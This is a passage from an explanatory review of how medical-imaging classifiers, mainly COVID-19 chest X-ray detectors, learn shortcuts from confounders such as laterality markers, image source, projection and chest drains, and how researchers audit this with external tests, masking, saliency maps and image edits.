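They concluded that shortcuts were the best remaining explanation for the drop. The relabelling check makes one alternative less likely, but it doesn't fully match the two groups of patients, because the signs a radiologist notes in routine work may be fainter than those in a published figure. It also doesn't test whether unfamiliar image processing caused part of the drop. Their experiments with swapped markers and generated images give stronger evidence for shortcuts because they changed the cues directly.

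### An AUC below chance

Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried to remove the obvious confounders before training. They left out images of young children and images from PDF files, and used only frontal X-rays. They used a second network to locate the lungs and cropped each image to a rectangle around them, which was meant to cut off dates, letters and arrows near the edges. All their negative images showed patients with other kinds of pneumonia, so the detector could not succeed just by separating sick lungs from healthy ones. The collection had 655 COVID-19 images from archives in Spain, Germany and the United States, and 1,069 pneumonia images from the NIH, CheXpert and PadChest datasets.

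The network was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on photographs, and the team retrained only a small part of it. When they trained it on a mix of all the sources and tested it on other images from those sources, it performed very well, as in earlier publications. They then trained it on one source per class. With positives from Hannover Medical School in Germany and negatives from the NIH, the AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. With positives from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and negatives from PadChest, the same Spanish pairing as in Dataset II, the AUC was 0.96 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.63 on images from others.

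The score of 1.00 should have been a warning even without an external test. Radiologists don't routinely or accurately diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone, and Ben Ahmed and colleagues think it unlikely that any algorithm could separate it perfectly from other pneumonia by how the lungs look. The two archives are much easier to tell apart, because the Hannover images were raw pixel values, while the NIH had already set its images' grey levels for display. The team converted everything to the same 8-bit range, but neither this nor cropping undoes earlier processing. Dack and Dai could identify an image's source from the heart and lung region alone, so it is plausible that enough of a signature remained to distinguish the archives.

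The AUC of 0.38 is more unusual, because it means that on the new sources the network usually gave higher scores to patients with other pneumonia than to patients with COVID-19. A result this far below 0.5 means that the scores carry information about which group an image belongs to, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.62.

In the datasets of DeGrave and colleagues, the link between projection and COVID-19 reverses in this way. In Dataset II, AP images were far more common among the positives, so a network could learn to rate them as more likely to be positive. In Dataset I, they were less common among the positives (26%) than among the negatives (40%). Rating AP images higher scores 0.77 on Dataset II but would score 0.43 on Dataset I. The signs of COVID-19 in the lungs are unlikely to reverse like this, because they should not be more common in patients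 without the disease.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues take the AUC of 0.38 as strong evidence that the network relied on confounders, meaning that something about the images other than the disease dominated the scores. But this may not have been the same cue that the network used in training, because the positives and negatives in the external test also came from different archives. If one archive's unfamiliar brightness raised all its scores, the AUC could be well above or below 0.5 even if the network had never used brightness to recognise Hannover images. With only a handful of archives, the direction of such an effect depends partly on chance.

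For the same reason, the effective sample is much smaller than the number of images. Ben Ahmed and colleagues report a p-value of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷⁰ for the difference between seen and unseen sources. They used McNemar's test, which compares two sets of predictions for the same cases, but their two sets of images were different. The drop from 1.00 to 0.38 is too large to need a test, but the p-value can't be used to predict the result with other archives.

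The 0.63 for the Spanish pairing is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned some real signs of COVID-19, as Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest, or a confounder from Valencia may have happened to work on images from elsewhere. They raise the second possibility because the network trained on the Spanish positives was right on 88% of COVID-19 images from Arkansas, compared with 68% for the one trained on the German positives. However, every image in that comparison was positive, so a network that called more images positive would also do better.

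Pedrosa and colleagues also found that COVID-19 detectors performed well on X-rays from the dataset they were trained on and much worse on X-rays from other datasets, according to *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*.

### Other causes of a generalization gap

An external test can show that a detector fails, but not which cue it used. Ben Ahmed and colleagues could not tell from the AUCs whether their network had relied on the scanner, the processing or the patient's position. They tried saliency maps, but the results were inconclusive. They acknowledge that they had too few sources to attribute the drop in performance definitively to any one difference between them.

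Unfamiliar image processing alone can cause a large drop in performance, as it probably did for Shin and colleagues' Vietnamese model, and it may explain some of the drop in the COVID-19 studies. Differences between patients could also contribute, since a network trained on striking published cases might rely on the lungs as intended and still miss mild disease.

DeGrave and colleagues' AUCs do not establish their conclusion that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They argue that half of the performance disappeared in the external test, and that some of the rest came from confounders that both datasets share. This assumes that shortcuts produced all of the lost performance. If unfamiliar image processing made real disease harder to recognise, some of the lost performance had come from genuine signs.

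An external test can miss some confounders. DeGrave and colleagues trained separate networks to recognise X-ray projection and the patient's sex, and these also worked well on images from new hospitals. If either is associated with COVID-19 in the same direction at the training hospitals and the new ones, a detector can use it and keep its AUC. An external AUC of 0.76 therefore does not measure how well the model detects the disease itself.

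Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest a cleaner comparison between X-rays of the same COVID-19 patient from two sources, with full information about the machines and settings, though they did not have such pairs. If the two images were taken close together in time, the disease would be nearly the same in both, so a large change in the score would have to come from something else.

Roberts and colleagues also recommend running the detector on X-rays from before the pandemic, where every positive result is false. This can reveal a detector that responds to any severe pneumonia or to a portable machine. The old images need to come from an archive that supplied none of the training negatives, because a network that has learned to call every NIH image negative would pass on more NIH images.

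### How common the flaws were

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 on machine learning models that diagnosed COVID-19, or predicted its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212, of which 415 passed an initial screening. In the 2021 journal version, they covered 62 adequately documented studies and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use. The preprint gives the breakdown for 61 studies.

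Reviewers rated 54 of those 61 studies at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven at unclear risk in at least one. The most common problem was the choice of patients, which put 45 studies at high risk. Only 13 studies reported an external test, meaning one on data from a different source, and one of these was the study that had unknowingly tested on its own training data.

The reviewers rated the studies' designs without running the models, so these figures show how common the conditions for shortcuts were, not how many models used one. A study could also get a poor rating for other reasons, such as having too few COVID-19 images. On the other hand, the 61 studies were the better-documented ones, because Roberts and colleagues had excluded 258 others at the quality screening. They note, however, that some of the excluded studies appeared in leading journals and may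 have described good models poorly.

Few patients seem to have been diagnosed by such a system. According to the Allen School, there was evidence in 2021 that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the models whose methods DeGrave and colleagues had followed, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of the models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals were wary of liability. This was an informed guess, as he had no complete record of where the models were installed.

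Researchers continue to use merged public data. A recent review, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, still warns that poorly documented "remix" datasets can let models use site or device cues, which inflates their measured performance. *Epanechnikov nonparametric kernel density estimation based feature-learning* (November 2025) uses the COVID-19 Radiography Database, compiled by universities in Qatar and Bangladesh, which has 3,616 images of COVID-19, 10,192 of patients without lung disease, 6,012 of other lung opacities and 1,345 of viral pneumonia. The paper calls the database challenging, partly because the COVID-19 patients can be severely ill, with "numerous monitoring leads attached". The leads could make the task easier for a neural network, since wires across the chest may be simpler to detect than the disease.

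## Audits that edit or erase parts of the X-ray

After their COVID-19 detectors did badly on X-rays from new sources, DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues the networks had used. They made saliency maps, then trained another kind of network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and finally edited individual X-rays by hand to see whether the prediction changed. The hand edits give the most direct evidence because each one changes a single suspected cue and leaves the lungs unchanged.

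### Saliency maps and converted X-rays

The team made its saliency maps with a method called Expected Gradients, which compares the patient's X-ray $x$ with many reference images $x'$. DeGrave and colleagues took the references from $D$, the COVID-19-negative training images. The contribution of pixel $i$ to the model's output $f$ is

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

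The method blends the X-ray with a random reference image, where $\alpha$ is the X-ray's share of the blend. It calculates how fast the output rises as pixel $i$ of the blend gets brighter, then multiplies this rate by the pixel's brightness in the X-ray minus its brightness in the reference. The average over many references and blends is the pixel's contribution. Suppose a pixel inside the laterality marker has a brightness of 1.0 in this X-ray and 0.2 on average in the references, and the output always rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness. The pixel's contribution is then (1.0 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4. The contributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for this X-ray and the average output for the references.

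The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, so the detectors may have picked up some real signs of COVID-19. But they also often highlighted laterality markers, which differed between the positive and negative sources, and arrows and other annotations found only in the GitHub-COVID images. Other highlighted areas included the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19. In one positive X-ray, only the diaphragm was highlighted. DeGrave and colleagues thought these regions probably reflected the projection and the patient's position. The maps can't confirm this, because they show where the influential pixels are but not which features of those pixels the network used.

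The second method, CycleGAN, trains two image generators together. Generator $G$ turns negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and generator $F$ does the reverse. Each has an opponent, called a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones of the target class while the generator learns to fool it. On its own, this would allow $G$ to return the same convincing positive X-ray for every patient. Training therefore also penalises the generators if an image doesn't return to its original state after both conversions:

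$$L_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1\big]$$

Here $x$ is a negative image, $y$ is a positive one, and the double bars are the sum of absolute pixel differences. Penalizing these differences encourages the generators to keep the patient's anatomy and change mainly what distinguishes the two classes.

The generators made both lungs whiter to add COVID-19 and darker to remove it. This fits how the disease looks to radiologists and suggests that a network can learn real signs of it from these datasets. But the generators also frequently added or removed markers and annotations, and they changed the brightness of the image borders.

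The generators learn from the images and labels without access to the COVID-19 detector. Their changes therefore show how the two classes differ in the data, which can reveal a cue but doesn't prove that the detector used it. DeGrave and colleagues ran the converted images through their detectors, which reliably assigned them to the new class. The changes were enough to reverse the diagnosis, but the test can't separate the effects of the lungs, markers and borders because they all changed together.

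### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

For the direct tests, the team swapped the laterality markers between one COVID-19-positive and one negative X-ray. In another negative test image, they moved the shoulders and collarbones to the top corners. They measured each effect as a change in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The last two columns below are derived from the reported changes and p-values.

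| Edit | Change in log odds | Change in odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative image | +6.57 | multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

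How these changes affect the diagnosis depends on the starting probability. If a detector gave a negative image a 0.1% probability of COVID-19, the new marker would raise it to 99.9%, and moving the shoulders would raise it to 42%. If the detector gave a positive image a 99.9% probability, the swapped marker would lower it only to 78%, so the image would still count as positive.

The idea for the shoulder test came from the saliency maps, which highlighted the shoulders in the positive images but not in the negative ones. The shoulders tended to be at the upper border in the positive images and were slightly lower in the negative ones. When the team moved the shoulders of a negative image up to the corners, the map highlighted them in that image too.

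The swap provides the direct evidence about markers that the study by Zech and colleagues lacked, at least for COVID-19 detectors. However, the figures come from single examples, one pair of images for the markers and one X-ray for the shoulders. The random patches show that the marker mattered more than nearly any other area of the same size in those two images, but not how often a marker would change the prediction across the whole dataset or how much of the detectors' AUC came from markers.

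### Classifying X-rays without the lungs

Other teams covered the lungs and tested how well a network could still classify the X-rays. An early example is *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020), which used four collections: the NIH images, CheXpert, the X-rays of young children that many COVID-19 studies had used as controls, and GitHub-COVID, which then had 144 frontal X-rays. Maguolo and Nanni scaled each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and blacked out a central 300-by-300-pixel square, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to identify which collection each image came from.

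The AUC was at least 0.93 for every pair of collections. The team also tried to make the images more alike by equalizing their contrast and cropping them to similar proportions, this time with a smaller square, and the lowest AUC was still 0.92. The network recognized COVID-19 images less well than these figures suggest. In the first test, it assigned only 88 of the 144 to the right collection. Maguolo and Nanni explain that the AUC was high mainly because the network rarely mistook other images for GitHub-COVID ones.

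Since GitHub-COVID usually supplied all the positive images in the merged datasets of 2020, a network could score highly on those datasets without using the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni conclude that the published networks were learning patterns unrelated to COVID-19. Their experiment can't establish that, because a network trained on whole images might still have used the lungs. They also recommend that papers using this collection report how well a model does by recognising the source alone, which is sound advice whether or not the published networks used the lungs.

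They then trained the network to separate GitHub-COVID from two of the other collections and tested it with the third as the negatives, again with the lungs covered. The AUC was 0.68 with the NIH images as negatives, 0.62 with CheXpert and 0.36 with the children's X-rays. The network classified nearly every image as positive. Maguolo and Nanni think it had learned the distinctive features of the two negative collections and treated everything else as COVID-19. The children's X-rays looked least like the known negatives, so they got the highest scores. This may also help explain the AUC of 0.38 that Ben Ahmed and colleagues found on new sources, since a similar result occurred here with most of the lungs hidden.

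Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran a more thorough masking study on PadChest, where patients with and without each finding come from the same hospital. They used 93,203 frontal X-rays and five labels: pneumonia, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung tissue and air around the lungs. With lung outlines that another team had generated automatically, they made five versions of every image:

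- the full X-ray
- the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the X-ray with a black rectangle over the lungs
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

They trained DenseNet-121 models on each version of the images and tested every model on all versions. When the training and test images had the same masking, the AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs was between 0.85 and 0.93. For pneumonia, models trained and tested with a black rectangle over the lungs still had an AUC of 0.74.

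The team also fitted a logistic regression model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray's projection. Its AUC was 0.60 for pneumonia and between 0.70 and 0.77 for the other four labels. The image models trained without lungs did better on all five, so the rest of the X-ray must contain information about the labels beyond those three facts. Some of it may concern how ill the patient was, for instance through visible tubes or other equipment.

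Those models had never seen the lungs, so their scores show which cues were available outside them. The models trained on full X-rays are more relevant to ordinary practice. For all five labels, they did better when the lungs were blacked out along their outline than when only the lungs were visible. With only the lungs visible, their AUC was near or below chance (0.5) for pneumonia, fluid and collapsed tissue. When Sourget and colleagues gradually enlarged the black area over the lungs, the pneumonia AUC stayed above chance until the whole image was black.

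A radiology resident with five years of experience read 75 of the test images, 15 from each version. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two of them, both in images where the mask followed the outline of the lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which this mask leaves visible. The models apparently used information that a doctor wouldn't normally use. But only one person read the images, and the resident also found the full X-rays difficult, partly because they weren't told the projection. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the resident's success rate on full images.

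### What a mask leaves behind

A network trained on full X-rays has had no training on images with the middle blacked out, so its output for such an image may be a poor guide to how it processes normal X-rays. One type of masked image may also be more unfamiliar to the network than another. Sourget and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the network's embeddings of masked and full images, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The average was 0.90 for images without the lungs and 0.76 for images with only the lungs.

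When the visible area was the rectangle around the lungs, the similarity rose to 0.89 and the AUC also rose considerably. The models may therefore have performed poorly on the lungs alone partly because the images looked strange. But the rectangle also brings back the heart and the edges of the lungs, and Sourget and colleagues warn against reading much into these similarities. Their result is good evidence that the full-image models used cues outside the lungs, but weaker evidence that the models couldn't use the lungs.

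Retraining on masked images avoids the problem of unfamiliarity, but it produces a different model that may have learned cues the original ignored. It can also complicate later tests. Sourget and colleagues expected models trained without the lungs to do badly at another hospital, and their AUCs on 22,004 NIH images were only 0.51 to 0.63. But the NIH images were unmasked, so both the hospital and the visible lungs were new to the models. Models trained on lungs cut out along their outline did about as badly, at 0.53 to 0.60.

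A mask that follows the outline of the lungs can also reveal disease, because fluid or an enlarged heart can change that outline. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues add that pneumonia can blur the border of the lungs, so the software that draws the mask may fail more often on patients who have it. They replaced their lung-shaped masks with rectangles on images from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and found no significant difference in the results. *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* describes boxes that serve the same purpose. The 0.74 for pneumonia in PadChest also came from images with rectangular masks, so the outline of the lungs can't explain it.

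Sourget and colleagues found a clear example of a misleading outline in photographs of the back of the eye. They trained models to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on 1,345 photographs from three types of camera. To diagnose glaucoma, doctors look at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and judge how much of the disc its pale cup fills. The initial results looked reassuring because models that used only the disc reached an AUC of 0.78, while those trained and tested on photographs without the disc reached 0.58, or 0.44 if a rectangle covered it.

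The team then enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma photographs but not in the healthy ones. Even with the smallest enlargement, the AUC of the disc-only model rose to 1.0. The model had apparently learned to treat a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size alone doesn't indicate the disease. So even when a mask or saliency map shows that a model uses the correct region, the model may be using the wrong feature of it. Average disc size also differs between populations, so this rule could fail more often for some than for others.

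Finally, a mask over the lungs can leave real signs of disease visible. Fluid collects around the lungs rather than in them, and the heart still shows between them if the mask follows their outline. High scores for fluid or an enlarged heart therefore don't necessarily mean that the model used a confounder. A high score for pneumonia is more informative, because pneumonia affects the lungs themselves and a rectangular mask hides most of what a doctor would look for. Even then, the model may have detected a related condition elsewhere in the image, so the score doesn't prove that it relied on the scanner or the projection.

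### Contrast and sharpness

Masks and saliency maps are suited to cues found in a specific part of the image. An X-ray's contrast and sharpness affect every pixel, including those in the lungs. If a network used contrast, a saliency map could highlight the lungs and look reasonable.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for such cues with networks they called shortcut detectives. They took 46,894 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, all without findings, and randomly split them into two equal groups. They altered only the contrast in one group, then trained a network to tell the groups apart. Neither group showed disease, so the network had to learn the difference in contrast. They trained other networks the same way for sharpness.

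Zhang and colleagues then tested each detective in two ways on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, a hospital system in the United States. The positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and the same months, so the team expected no systematic difference in contrast or sharpness. A good detective should therefore be unable to separate the two classes, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. Pneumonia whitens the lungs, so a detective that responded to the disease itself would have failed this test. For the second test, the team added the artificial change to either the positive or the negative images. The detectives then separated the classes perfectly, with AUCs of 1.00 or 0.00 depending on which class had the change.

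The researchers tried five network designs, including a vision transformer, and all of them passed. They then used the detectives on other datasets. These are the AUCs for the DenseNet-121 versions:

| Dataset | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx (merged public sources) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (11 hospitals in Valencia) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
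| MIDRC (several US institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

In COVIDx, the public collection behind COVID-Net, both cues were clearly associated with the diagnosis. In the other three datasets, the AUCs were no further from 0.5 than on the Henry Ford images. The BIMCV data here had positive and negative patients from the same regional collection, unlike the Spanish pairing that DeGrave and colleagues used.

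These audits examine only a dataset, so they can reveal a confounder before anyone trains a diagnostic model. To test how diagnostic models then perform, Zhang and colleagues trained one COVID-19 detector on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. The COVIDx model had an AUC of 1.00 internally and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. The Henry Ford model had an AUC of 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 externally. Maguolo and Nanni describe earlier work by Castiglioni and colleagues, who reached a similar AUC of 0.80 with their own dataset of positive and negative patients. An AUC of about 0.8 may be closer to how well COVID-19 can be detected from an X-ray.

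The comparison is consistent with the COVIDx model using contrast or sharpness, but doesn't prove it. COVIDx merges several sources, which probably differ in other ways too, and the team didn't test whether changing an image's contrast changed this model's diagnosis. A detective model also finds only the cue it was trained on, so a dataset with a clean result for contrast and sharpness could still have confounded markers, projections or patient ages.

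### Adding disease to a normal X-ray

Image generators have improved since the CycleGAN experiments, and researchers can now describe the change they want in words. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adds a chosen finding to an existing X-ray. It combines RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays from text, with a public image-editing method. The editor adds random noise to the original X-ray and then removes it step by step, guided by a prompt such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). Ideally, the result shows the same patient with one more finding.

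Two readers checked 800 edited images made from 100 normal X-rays and judged 93% realistic. For the six findings that Cooke and colleagues went on to use, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of cases. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, so the realism figure may be too high. The edits were also less specific than intended. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of images when the prompt asked only for fluid in the lungs (edema), and in 35% to 50% for the other prompts.

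The team then tested four publicly available classifiers on normal X-rays before and after an edit. Two were DenseNet-121 networks and two were foundation models, meaning large models pretrained on many images. To make the outputs comparable, the researchers converted each one into a percentile among that model's predictions for the whole dataset. Adding one finding raised the predictions for the others in all four models. With Ark+, one of the foundation models, adding a lung mass raised the predictions by 20 to 58 percentile points. With ElixrB, the other foundation model, the predictions for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 points.

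Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use other diseases as shortcuts. Unlike a hospital or a marker, this kind of confounder is a real illness, but not the one being predicted. Some of the increases were probably correct, because the edits often enlarged the heart as well, but that can't easily explain why adding edema raised the prediction for a hernia.

Another possible explanation is that RoentMod's edits might also change the contrast of the whole image, and a classifier could respond by raising several predictions at once. Work by Zhang and colleagues makes this more plausible. They tested their contrast detective on synthetic normal X-rays from RoentGen, whose weights RoentMod uses, and real normal ones from MIMIC-CXR. Contrast alone separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.05, where 0.5 is chance. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that RoentMod's edits may include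 changes too subtle for a human reader to see, and their stress test compared edited images with untouched originals. A useful control would be to run the same X-ray through the editor with a prompt for a normal chest and measure how much the predictions change.

The team also trained a DenseNet-121 on real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones, and compared it with a model trained on NIH images alone. On NIH images, the new model's AUC was 0.96 for edema, against 0.77 for the baseline, and 0.80 for pneumonia, against 0.74. The gains on PadChest were mostly smaller, with an AUC of 0.69 for pneumonia, against 0.67. Because the baseline was a ready-made model from a public library, other differences in training may explain part of the improvement. In the stress test, adding a finding to an image mostly no longer raised the predictions for other findings. The new model tended to underestimate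 other findings when one was present, which Cooke and colleagues attribute to synthetic images that added only one finding at a time.

### Can saliency maps find a confounder?

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI, which includes saliency maps and generated images, should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients. External tests can miss confounders that hospitals share, so they had good reason to want a further check. But requiring explanations would protect patients only if the explanations reliably reveal confounders, which several groups have tested.

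Cooke and colleagues cite work by Arun and colleagues (2021) and Adebayo and colleagues (2018) in which some saliency maps barely changed after the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Such maps mostly reflect the edges and shapes in the image. According to Sourget and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that SHAP, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in output, did better than gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM on medical images with shortcuts.

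Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the most relevant test for hospital markers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted cues in hand and knee X-rays and in photographs of dogs, so they knew which cue each model should have learned. In one case, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty and trained a network to estimate the stage of bone development. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

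To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a model "spurious" if the prediction switched in more than 85% of cases, and "normal" if it switched in fewer than 10% for every cue. This test resembles DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap, but it measures the effect over many images instead of one pair.

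Adebayo and colleagues then compared four kinds of saliency map from the two groups of models. When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the maps could show that a spurious model used it. The maps worked less well for the blurred background. When the researchers looked only at images without the cue, as someone unaware of it might, the maps couldn't reliably distinguish a spurious model from a normal one.

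The maps also highlighted cues that the model didn't rely on, so a bright marker on a map doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues preferred Expected Gradients partly because it is mathematically guaranteed to assign no contribution to unimportant pixels. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test that method, but they tested Integrated Gradients, the simpler method it extends, which has the same guarantee. The guarantee may not help much here, because a bright tag can slightly affect a model's output without changing its decision.

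People may not draw the right conclusion even from a good map. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a model on photographs in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The maps highlighted the backgrounds, but users still didn't convincingly reject the model. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible spurious cues, no type of explanation helped them identify the faulty models. With a warning, there was evidence that one type helped, but only for visible cues. That type measures how strongly the model responds to a concept the user defined in advance, so the user must already suspect the right cue.

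Some models have built-in explanations, which may make a visible cue easier to notice. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes one that produces a picture of the typical evidence for each disease. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to CheXpert images of patients with enlarged hearts, and the text was clearly legible in the model's picture for that condition. It also appeared faintly in the picture for edema, probably because the two conditions often occur together. A reader could notice this text without knowing about it beforehand, but a difference in contrast between hospitals would be much harder to spot.

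This evidence doesn't support using saliency maps alone as a safety check. The maps helped DeGrave and colleagues because they suggested specific edits, which the team then tested. Before a model is used clinically, it would be more informative to change each suspected cue in a large sample of X-rays and report how often the model's diagnosis changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted tags.

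## Confounders that come from medical care itself

Most of the cues that DeGrave and colleagues edited, such as the style of a laterality marker, were specific to particular archives. A model that relies on them will usually do worse at a new hospital, so an external test can reveal the problem. Other confounders come from the way doctors treat patients and decide who needs an urgent X-ray. Hospitals tend to have similar practices, so these cues stay associated with the disease when a model moves between them. Examples include portable X-rays of very ill patients, which made up much of the Mount Sinai data, and chest drains, which researchers have studied repeatedly.

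### Chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the air. It would then find patients whom doctors have already treated, and could miss those who still need treatment. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

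An external test might not expose such a network. Suppose it detects only drains, and gives one high score to everyone with a drain and one low score to everyone without. If a share $a$ of the patients with pneumothorax and a share $b$ of the other patients have a drain, and ties count as half, then

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

In the NIH test images that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain. If we assume that 5% of patients without a pneumothorax also had a drain, a model that detected only drains would have an AUC of 0.875, and it would have the same AUC at any hospital with these proportions. The model would give all patients without drains the same score, so its AUC among them would be 0.5.

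Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied Zech's public reproduction of CheXNet, a pneumonia detector that also predicts pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set for drains. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. They call this problem hidden stratification, in which a label covers several unrecorded subgroups and good average performance hides poor performance in one of them.

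The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If both subgroups had been compared with the same negative images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the subgroup AUCs, 0.91, so the comparisons may have used different negatives. But the gap between the subgroups is much larger than this discrepancy, and another team has found a similar gap in different data.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained DenseNet-121 networks on CheXpert images, half of them with pneumothorax. CheXpert has no drain labels, so two data science students learned what drains look like and searched the images until they had 300 pneumothoraces with one. For the NIH images, the team used Oakden-Rayner's labels. Each test had 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, and none of the images without pneumothorax showed a drain. These are the AUCs after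 training on 24,000 images:

| Pneumothorax images in the test | CheXpert (internal) | NIH (external) |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The model's AUC was 8 points higher for patients with drains than for those without at the training hospital, and about 16 points higher at the new one. A developer who tested the model on all patients together would see little of this gap. If 80% of the pneumothoraces had drains, as in the NIH test set, the AUCs in the table imply a modest overall fall, from about 0.83 at the training hospital to 0.78 at the new one. For patients without drains, the AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.66.

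More training data helped both groups but did little to close the gap. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues increased the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images, the external AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for cases with drains and from 0.58 to 0.66 for cases without.

If a network detects pneumothorax better in patients with a chest drain than in those without one, that doesn't prove it used the drain, because one group may be harder to diagnose. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a hip fracture detector that found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. Similarly, doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which may be easier to see. But the drain removes the air, so the pneumothorax may have shrunk by the time of the X-ray.

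Two other results make the shortcut a more likely explanation. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by their embeddings, without using the drain labels. In the group where the network made many errors, 17% of images had a drain, compared with 84% in the group where it made few. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that first locates the lungs and then also classifies the most suspicious patches. The team reports comparable performance with and without drains, so pneumothoraces without drains are not always harder for a network to detect. Most of the team worked for IBM, which was developing such tools.

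A stricter test would include patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, since a network that relies on drains should wrongly flag them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses test sets with equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. Drains are then equally common in patients with and without pneumothorax, so detecting drains alone gives an AUC of 0.5. A more direct test would be to digitally remove the drain from an X-ray and check the prediction again.

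### Hip fractures and triage

Hospitals also treat patients differently before a diagnosis. Someone who can't stand after a fall gets an urgent X-ray, perhaps on a different machine from someone whose hip has ached for months. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied how much of this a network can recognise in the image and whether it affects the diagnosis.

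One study used 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Each image came with five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order. The researchers trained a separate model to predict each of these 19 variables from the image, and another to predict fracture. All 20 models did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for predicting the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority and 0.78 for fracture.

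The hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image model. Adding the image did not improve the prediction. A doctor's suspicion evidently influences when, where and how urgently a patient gets an X-ray, so the records of those decisions contain much of the information needed to predict the diagnosis.

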